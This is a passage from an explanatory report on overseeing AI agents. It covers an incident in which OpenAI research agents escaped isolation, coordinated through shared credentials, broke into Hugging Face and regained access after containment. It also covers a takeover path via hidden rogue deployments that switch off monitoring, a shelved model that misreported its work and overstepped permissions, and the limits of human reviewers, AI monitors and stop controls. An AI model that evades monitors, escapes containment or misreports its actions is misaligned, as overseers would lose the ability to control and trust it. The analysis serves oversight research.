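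The Hugging Face incident is evidence for the first part of the chain. Agents behaved hazardously, damaged real systems and spread from one company to another, and OpenAI did not stop them before they broke in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models. Yet the attack lasted only days, and Hugging Face rebuilt the cluster it had wiped. The incident does not show that a larger failure would defeat every response, or that society could not rebuild.

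Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of catastrophe. They also decline to quantify the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, because there is no common scale for the two. Their framework helps identify missing evidence, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

### What the UN panel concluded

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saw the incident as a serious warning. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system. In its press release, the panel added that a local failure could cross organisational and national borders, which may make AI safety a matter of collective security. Almost three months earlier, Global Issues'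 *‘The science is here’* (2026) had reported the panel's finding that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will not violate instructions.

According to its summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. The panel did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because stopping one group of agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

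Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel blamed the model for a company's failure. They argue that harmful shortcuts were predictable because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They want companies to be legally liable, which would not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe. They also warn against reading agents' messages as evidence of human-like intentions.

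The warning about language is reasonable, since written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced an action. But the command logs show the break-in whatever the messages meant. Both explanations can also be true. In the formula, OpenAI's training contributed to the departure rate, while its weak isolation and slow response raised the share not caught in time. The panel did address the company's conduct, saying the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

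### Ajeya Cotra's path to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the incident, sees a possible route from similar behaviour to AI takeover. In her interview with Patel, she said an important mitigating factor was that the agents paid little attention to people and made little effort to hide from them. She thinks this probably depended on the circumstances and could easily have been different. If the agents had expected people to check their records, they might have worked as hard to deceive people as they did to deceive the automated scorer.

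The next step would be what she calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running inside an AI company without its knowledge. The agents in the incident worked within budgets that OpenAI had set, and during the period she studied they lacked the permissions to start other agents. With wider permissions, they could turn off the monitoring, launch new agents and assign those agents to help with the cheating.

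Such a group could grow along with the company. It might recruit each new model or tamper with its training data, while staff handed more and more of their work to AI. Investigators might miss the signs, because AI agents make so many ordinary mistakes that a deliberately misleading answer would look like another one. If governments and armies also came to depend on the same models, whoever controlled an AI company could eventually control weapons. Cotra points out that copies of one model might all respond in the same way, so an army of them would lack the checks that come from soldiers having separate minds.

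Cotra thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment within about six months unless companies greatly improve their security, and she does not rule out that they already can. She is forecasting only the ability to take this first step, not the chance of takeover. She is unsure when AI will start to speed up its own development dramatically. More time before then would give people more chances to discover a hidden group, though she doubts it would guarantee discovery.

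The first step is easier to test than the later ones, which depend on many assumptions about what goals agents would have and what people would fail to notice. A company could have a trusted team secretly start a few harmless, unauthorised agents on its own machines, then measure how long its security staff take to find them.

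## Can people supervise agents that act faster than they can read?

The harm from an agent's departures depends partly on how many of them people catch in time. A person can try to catch them before the agent acts, while it works, or after it finishes, and each kind of oversight requires something different from that person.

| Kind of oversight | Time | Knowledge | Authority and a way to stop the agent |
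|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A decision on every request, while the agent waits | What the action will do | Refusing is enough, if the agent can't continue without a yes |
| Watching and stepping in | Attention for the whole run | What normal progress looks like | Permission to interrupt, and a stop control that works quickly |
| Reviewing afterwards | As long as the record takes to read | How the agent should have done the work | Power to reject or reverse the result |

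In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that developers give users plenty of ways to intervene but little help knowing when to. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They also warn that an employee may take the blame for an agent's mistakes without having the authority or resources to prevent them.

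Even someone who notices a problem may have no working way to stop it, as Summer Yue found when her agent was deleting her email.

### The attention budget

Suppose a group of agents takes 20,000 actions in an eight-hour day, and a reviewer needs one minute to check each action. Working without a break, the reviewer can check 480 of them, or 2.4%. Checking them all would take 42 reviewers.

If 40 of the 20,000 actions are departures, a random sample of 480 has about a 62% chance of including at least one. The reviewer will probably find out that something is wrong. But on average the sample includes only about one of the 40, so random checks are much better at revealing a problem than at preventing harm.

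Choosing which actions to check helps more than checking faster. If 0.8% of 20,000 daily actions are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, one person could review all 160 in two hours and 40 minutes, at one minute each. This works only if something reliably separates those 160 actions from the rest.

One minute per check may also be too short. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check the answer against the full log.

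### How people handle permission requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless, because most requests are for routine commands. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them.

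A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

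The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make the automated check the default. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to catch even half of such commands.

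Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, such as a script's name without its code.

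People are more critical of plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because a plan comes once, in ordinary language, and users have opinions about how to do the work. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as one way to reduce fatigue, but this approval protects the user only if the agent follows the plan.

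Developers often assume that an agent will follow its plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents and found that they relied heavily on the plan to judge what the agent had actually done. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the interviews date from July and August 2025, so the findings may not represent developers in general or current practice.

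### Watching agents and reviewing their work

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did more than glance at an agent's progress while it worked. They split large jobs into small tasks and put their effort into writing instructions beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards. Two said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them usually stopped it and started again with a new prompt. During review, developers found code they hadn't written slower to understand, and felt they had to reread all of it each time the agent fixed something.

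A reviewer who checks only the result can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining the steps. This case comes from one laboratory and doesn't show how often output checks miss such errors.

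*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often reviewers miss errors. Thirty-six people each received six Python programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and in the other two passed the check but broke one of the requirements (a "silent defect"). The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

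People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. These times cover whole tasks, not single actions, and finding and fixing a defect adds time. But if a useful check takes ten minutes, the reviewer in the attention budget can check only 48 actions a day, or 0.24% of the total.

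### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

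AI advice can still improve people's results overall, even when they are poor at catching the system's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. But when they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model gave no citation and only 35% if it gave one. Citations also made them more likely to accept correct advice.

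*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathologists to judge whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This effect is smaller than the one found in radiologists, but the figures can't be compared directly because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

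### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. It builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves operators with only the rare, difficult cases and takes away the daily practice that would prepare them. An accountant who approves an agent's bookkeeping all year may have lost the skill to spot an odd entry by the time one appears.

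Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop could weaken supervision further, though they do not measure it. Tired or unpractised supervisors approve work that merely looks good, and developers may count those approvals as success when they train the next model. Training would then reward confident summaries and simple plans, which are easy to approve without much thought. This would be a form of reward hacking in which the supervisor's approval is the faulty proxy.

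The argument combines two effects that need different evidence. The first is that people pay less attention during a session, which fits Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5%. The second is that they lose skills lastingly, for which the evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that they write worse essays afterwards. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their own coding skills were getting rusty. A convincing test would measure how well people do the job without AI, randomly assign half of them to supervise agents for some months, and then test everyone again without AI.

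### Nobody is expert in everything

An agent that works in many fields is hard to supervise even when people have extra time to check its work. The maker of a narrow invoice program can find an accountant to supervise it, but a general office agent may draft a lease, translate a safety notice and revise a tax return in one morning, and few people could judge all three.

In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Suppose a reviewer catches 57% of errors in fields they know and 17% elsewhere. If an agent works only in a field they know, they catch 57% of its errors. If it spreads its work and its errors evenly over ten fields and the reviewer knows two of them, they catch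 25%.

A reviewer outside their field also must rely more on surface signs, such as fluent writing, passed tests and citations. The physicians' results suggest how misleading these signs can be. Fruit-fly averages look fine to anyone who doesn't know that the method requires a separate calculation for each fly.

An employer could send each piece of work to a specialist. That restores some of the lost skill, but the employer then needs ten specialists instead of one, and the agent may have to wait for them. It can also leave nobody responsible for how the pieces fit together, for example when a translated safety notice contradicts the lease.

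### Design changes that might help reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies under six headings:

- friction at important moments, such as making reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's;
- reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and grouping related actions into one review;
- measuring the quality of oversight, for instance by planting known errors;
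- training in how to judge AI output, and regular practice at the job without AI;
- breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks;
- choosing reviewers who know the subject, do not gain from approving the work, and have no output targets that punish careful checking.

Each of these has drawbacks. If recording a view first adds a minute to each check, the reviewer can do only 240 checks instead of 480. Planting errors and timing reviews are forms of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues note that Goodhart's law applies to them, since employees may learn to appear careful. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

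Some experimental results are relevant to planted errors. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed people how their solutions had performed. People then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice could explain part of the increase. The effect of seeing a failure may also be brief. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This weakly suggests that planted errors need to be frequent, since the second figure comes from only six people.

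Better displays have helped less than designers hoped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people using the existing display missed small but important errors, such as unwanted garlic puffs and fries in a pizza order. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how much people like it.

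If mistakes can be undone, people have to catch fewer of them in advance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests giving developers checkpoints and a way to undo an agent's actions, letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, and having the agent confirm the goal before it starts. In the attention budget, people would then have to approve only the 160 irreversible actions. Four people could take 40 each, keeping each below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers did worst. But even early in their sessions, those testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Fewer requests will help only if people also examine each one better, or if automated checks catch what they miss.

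### Would better-aligned agents need less checking?

One reply to these worries is that better alignment will reduce the need for human checks. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to supervise because people become complacent, but the drop in errors could outweigh this effect. Suppose an agent departs from its instructions in 0.2% of actions and reviewers catch half of these departures, leaving 0.1% of actions as uncaught departures. If a new model departs from its instructions in 0.02% of actions, the uncaught rate would fall to a fifth of what it was, even if reviewers caught nothing.

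The reply is therefore right about the risk of each action. Total harm could still rise if people responded by giving the agent more than five times as much work, or work where mistakes do more than five times as much harm.

People would also need evidence that the new rate is 0.02%. If a random sample of n actions contains no departures, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% therefore takes 15,000 checks that find no departures. That is about 31 days' work for one reviewer, and it assumes the reviewer never misses a departure. Better alignment may reduce the need for routine approval, but somebody still has to check carefully enough to show that alignment has improved.

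### Do experienced users supervise more selectively?

Another reply is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead choose carefully when to intervene. This fits Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than newer users do. Anthropic also reports that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

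These figures show that people change how they supervise, but not that they step in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions were therefore meant to help finish the task, and a user who reliably notices that an agent is stuck could still miss it copying a password.

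In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often used AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did, but people with stronger Python skills were better at it. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a small benefit from experience with agents, but it suggests that subject knowledge helps more. Anthropic could test this by occasionally showing its most experienced users, with their consent, a harmless imitation of a dangerous action and recording how often they stop it.

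## Which technical and organisational safeguards reduce the risk?

People catch too few of an agent's mistakes to be the only safeguard, so companies also restrict what agents can access, check them with software and prepare to stop them. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report drawing on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Access restrictions are separate from oversight and limit the damage when it fails.

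The office agent from the earlier estimate can show how each safeguard works. It answers customers' letters, files documents and pays invoices, taking 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day. About 20 of these depart from what people want, and 80 are irreversible.

### Narrow permissions

Under the security principle of least privilege, an agent can use only the files, accounts and tools that its current job requires. While the office agent answers letters, it can read customers' records and save drafts, but can't delete a record or open the payment system. While it pays invoices, it can pay only suppliers on a staff-maintained list.

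Such a restriction works even when a summary drops a rule, as in the Tencent simulations, because the agent cannot break it.

The Hugging Face incident shows the danger of giving agents wider permissions than they need. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. They needed it to download packages, but it also let them leave files for one another. OpenAI found that the agents used this credential to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw.

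Permissions also have to cover indirect routes. The agents' machines had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the package service, which had one. Similarly, an office agent that can't send email might save a letter in a folder whose contents another program sends automatically.

A single barrier is rarely enough. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one. One set of network controls surrounds each virtual machine and another surrounds the whole cluster, so a failure in one layer doesn't open the rest. The company is also developing tools that use its own models to search these defences for gaps, because a small configuration change can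 reopen one.

The main drawback of restricting an agent's access is that it can't finish some of its work. If 2% of letters need a record the agent can't open, a person has to handle those letters. A blocked agent may also look for a way around the block, as OpenAI's agents did when they couldn't reach files they needed. The office should therefore give its agent an approved way to report that it is stuck, and developers should avoid training that scores an honest report as a failure.

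### Approval for costly or irreversible actions

The office can decide in advance which actions need approval, and have the software hold them until a person approves them. This safeguard doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about when to ask. Reviewing the 80 irreversible actions for two minutes each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes a day.

If more actions are reversible, a reviewer can check the irreversible ones more closely in the same time. The office could hold routine letters for an hour before sending them and keep deleted files for 30 days. If that leaves 15 irreversible actions, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours. Nobody knows how much better the reviewer would do than Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands.

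A limit on individual actions can still allow a large total loss. If the office requires approval only for payments above $1,000, an agent that misreads a duplicate invoice could pay $900 fifty times and lose $45,000. A daily cap of $5,000 would stop it after the fifth payment. The cap would also delay legitimate payments on busy days, and any approval rule makes the agent wait when the reviewer is away.

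### An AI reviewer before risky steps

A second model can read a proposed action and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an auto-review mode in which another model checks any tool call that needs extra permissions before it runs. In an Anthropic experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of planted commands, far more than the human testers did.

An AI reviewer adds computing costs, delays and false alarms. Suppose the office sends 1,000 risky actions a day to the reviewer and two of them are departures. If the reviewer blocks 89% of departures and 2% of harmless actions, it blocks about 1.8 departures and 20 harmless actions a day. Only about one block in 12 is justified, so staff may get used to overriding the reviewer.

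A copy of the agent's model is the easiest reviewer to set up, but it shares the agent's blind spots, so it will probably accept the same forged invoices. A reviewer can also repeat the agent's mistake if it sees only the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out a customer's instruction to wait, even an excellent reviewer may approve the action.

Using another developer's model as the reviewer helps, but different models also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The office could reduce the problem by giving the reviewer the customer's original instructions and asking it narrow questions, such as whether the bank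 details match the supplier's record. A second AI supplier would also gain access to the office's data.

### Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

Reviewers are often weaker than the agents they check, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Results on how well weaker models supervise stronger ones are mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor, and with an improved training method it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. A strong model can therefore do more than copy a weak supervisor's mistakes, but GPT-4 still fell short of its full ability.

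Debate between strong models can help a weaker judge choose the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two strong models argued for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

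The benefit of oversight depends heavily on the task and on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games and the Elo rating system from chess. They considered an overseer rated 400 points below the system it supervised. A chess player at that disadvantage would expect to score about 9%. The overseer's estimated success rate was 52% in debate, but only 9% to 14% in the other three games, one of which involved detecting backdoors in code.

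These results support giving a weaker reviewer easy questions. Checking that a payment matches an invoice takes much less ability than running an accounts department, so a small model may do it well. But judging whether the agent's tax advice is sound may take as much ability as writing it.

### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

An AI reviewer usually judges one action at a time, while a monitor can follow a whole run. Suppose the office agent creates a supplier record, changes the bank details an hour later and then pays the supplier $400. Each step may be within the agent's permissions, but a monitor that sees all three could raise an alarm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved, and should trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

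Isolating AI systems can't replace visibility into what they do. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that nobody can contain or control what they can't see.

Reading an agent's written reasoning can reveal problems that its actions don't show. If the office agent marks a contract as checked, the action looks normal, but the reasoning may show that the agent never opened the attachment. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring this reasoning promising but imperfect, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards. They also warn that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions about a model affect it. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and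 colleagues, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

Monitoring costs money for every run, and somebody has to respond to the alarms. It also creates a privacy problem, since the office's monitor would read every customer's letters. The office could limit the problem by keeping the records for a fixed period and letting staff open them only after an alarm, but if the period is short, it might delete the evidence of a failure that develops slowly.

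### OpenAI's tests after the incident

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and largely left out research jobs. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every job where a model has tools. OpenAI also tested whether its safeguards would have made a difference in July.

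| Safeguard | OpenAI's finding | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The software and standing instructions around its products | The tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold | The tests changed the software and the instructions together |
| Auto-review | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | A flag prevents harm only if it blocks the action or somebody responds |
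| Newer monitoring of written reasoning | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach | OpenAI revised the monitoring after the incident |

OpenAI ran these tests itself, retrospectively, and calls the first two results preliminary. It already knew what the agents had done, which made the tests easier than detecting an unfamiliar failure. Its report attributes the 100-fold reduction to ChatGPT's software in one place and to Codex's in another. In a stronger test, outsiders would plant new kinds of misbehaviour among ordinary runs, without warning the staff on duty, and count both the misses and the false alarms.

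Even a real 100-fold reduction might not prevent an attack, because a single agent that still broke in could pass its discovery to the rest.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards because ExploitGym measures what a model can do without them. Companies need such tests to learn which safeguards a model requires. While the safeguards are off, companies have to rely more on isolation and monitoring.

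### The power to stop an agent mid-task

When Summer Yue told her email agent to stop, it kept deleting messages. A more reliable stop control works outside the agent, by cutting off its access to the model.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the software then refuses the job's next request for model output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to temporarily stored permissions and says OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is back in service. This prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the system, but a fault in Control Room could halt much legitimate research.

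Deciding to stop an agent usually takes longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity, and pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts. It now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, before this rule, staff found the message board and let the run continue.

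The office agent takes about 21 actions a minute, so the delay matters.

| Time until the agent stops | Further actions |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 625 |
| 1 hour | 1,250 |

For clear violations, an automatic stop avoids most of this delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The office could also stop its agent automatically when it tries to pay an unlisted supplier. A person needs to review ambiguous alarms, and false alarms waste working time. Ten half-hour pauses a day would take up five of the agent's eight working hours.

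Stopping an agent can also leave damage behind. If the office agent is stopped after paying an invoice but before recording it, the next agent could pay it again. In OpenAI's case, agents running a different model found material on 19 July that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all jobs using the research model's family by 23 July, but found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A stop procedure therefore needs a list of every running copy and a plan for replacing any passwords the agents obtained.

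### Tests before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Both problems were reportedly worse than in its predecessor (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that development should be safe inside the company as well as for users (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

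The case shows that a test can change an expensive decision. It also shows a model becoming better at working alone and worse at staying within its authority. But one model can't establish a trend, and Claude Mythos 5.2 overstepped far less than Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's sandbox test.

The effect of a test also depends on who acts on the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company's leaders also have commercial reasons to release a model. They decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't show they would do the same under greater pressure from competitors.

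Pre-release tests would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI regards that standard as an aspiration because new abilities are hard to predict. Slowing down earlier in development is also expensive. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety.

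The office should run its own tests before it adopts an agent or accepts a new version of the model. It could replay old cases in a copy of its systems and compare the results with what experienced staff did. The tests need to be large, because an agent that departs from instructions in 0.2% of actions has about a 14% chance of completing 1,000 independent test actions without doing so. The agent might also behave better if it recognises the test.

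### Widening autonomy in stages

A company can give an agent more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages for the company's models. The models start in isolated environments, move to internal use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and then reach customers with further safeguards against misuse and misalignment. The office could apply the same principle to its agent's tasks.

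| Stage | The agent may | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft letters for staff to send | Staff check 1,500 drafts and find no serious departure |
| 2 | File documents and send routine letters after an hour's delay | Staff check 1,500 actions on real files and find no serious departure |
| 3 | Pay listed suppliers up to the daily cap | Staff find no serious departure in 1,500 payments |
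| 4 | Prepare larger payments for approval | Staff keep approving each one |

If 1,500 independent checks find no serious departures, and staff would have noticed any, there is 95% confidence that such departures occur in fewer than 0.2% of cases. This is weak evidence about the next stage, because an agent that writes good letters may still mishandle money. Each stage should therefore begin with a trial under realistic conditions, using reversible actions wherever possible.

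It should also be possible to return the office agent to an earlier stage, which could happen after a new model, a new tool or a serious mistake. After the July incident, OpenAI decided job by job whether to restart its models, with restrictions on their environment and network access, and did not automatically restart even lower-risk hacking tests. Staged autonomy is slow, and a competitor that skips the stages gets the savings earlier. No controlled trial has compared staged introduction with immediate full access, so the case for staging rests mainly on limiting the harm from early mistakes.

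### Investigating incidents

Investigating a failure can help prevent others, but only if the organisation recognises the failure and keeps the evidence. OpenAI's incident leaders missed the significance of the message board before the attack. The company is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

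Suppose the office agent pays a supplier that a manager had told it to leave unpaid. Staff should first save the manager's instruction, every summary of the conversation and a log that the agent can't edit. They can then repeat the task in a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time. They need to run each version many times because models choose their words partly at random. If restoring the instruction to the summary prevents the payment, the software around the model needs repair. If the agent still pays even with the instruction restored, the office should tighten the agent's permissions and report the case to the developer.

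Containment can make an incident harder to investigate. Shutting down OpenAI's research model reduced the risk of another attack, but it prevented the outside investigators from rerunning the test. Storing a dangerous model under restricted access keeps a rerun possible, but the model then has to be protected from theft and misuse.

OpenAI used its own staff and outside reviewers, including METR's investigators and the security company CrowdStrike, which helped check important findings. Outsiders are less likely than staff to defend the company's decisions, but they need access to confidential records, and an honest finding may expose the company to lawsuits. The investigation identified causes that OpenAI could act on, such as training tasks that rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. It is not yet known whether the changes will prevent similar incidents.

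### How much do several safeguards achieve together?

An extra safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches failures the others miss. Suppose narrow permissions prevent 5 of the office agent's 20 daily departures, and an AI reviewer stops 9 of the other 15. If a monitor built on a different model catches half of the remaining 6 in time, 3 get through. If the monitor instead shares most of the reviewer's blind spots and catches only 1, 5 get through. Both results are better than the original estimate of 10, but the monitor that shares the reviewer's blind spots catches a third as many departures as the other and costs about as much.

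OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the July attack and recommends several independent controls for each security goal. Simple limits are especially useful because they don't rely on a model's judgement. If the bank enforces the office's $5,000 daily cap and the agent can't change it, wrong payments can't exceed $5,000 a day, even if the agent, the reviewer and the monitor all accept the same forged invoice.

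## What limits on scope and autonomy have been proposed or made law?

A company can restrict its own agents but not those that other companies build and sell, so several researchers want limits that would apply to every developer. Some would restrict how much one system does, others would restrict how freely it acts, and others object only to certain combinations. Existing laws and commitments are milder, mostly adding duties for broad or autonomous systems while leaving developers free to build them.

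### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers could supply everything people want from a general agent through a collection of AI services, each with a limited job. His argument has four steps:

1. People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft.
2. No single service needs every ability.
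3. Meeting new demands does require a general ability to develop new services, but AI tools that help engineers design and test other tools can provide it.
4. The collection could therefore grow to cover every task without any one system pursuing goals across all of them.

Engineers could test each service separately and have competing services criticise one another's proposals. They could also control what information each service receives and whether it remembers anything between jobs. Drexler wants to limit a system's role, not its knowledge, so a translation service could still know a great deal about the world.

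Drexler wrote before today's large language models. Services that look separate to a customer may now run on one model and share its faults, which weakens the checks Drexler relies on. A developer could still restrict each service's tools and memory.

### Limits on a dangerous combination

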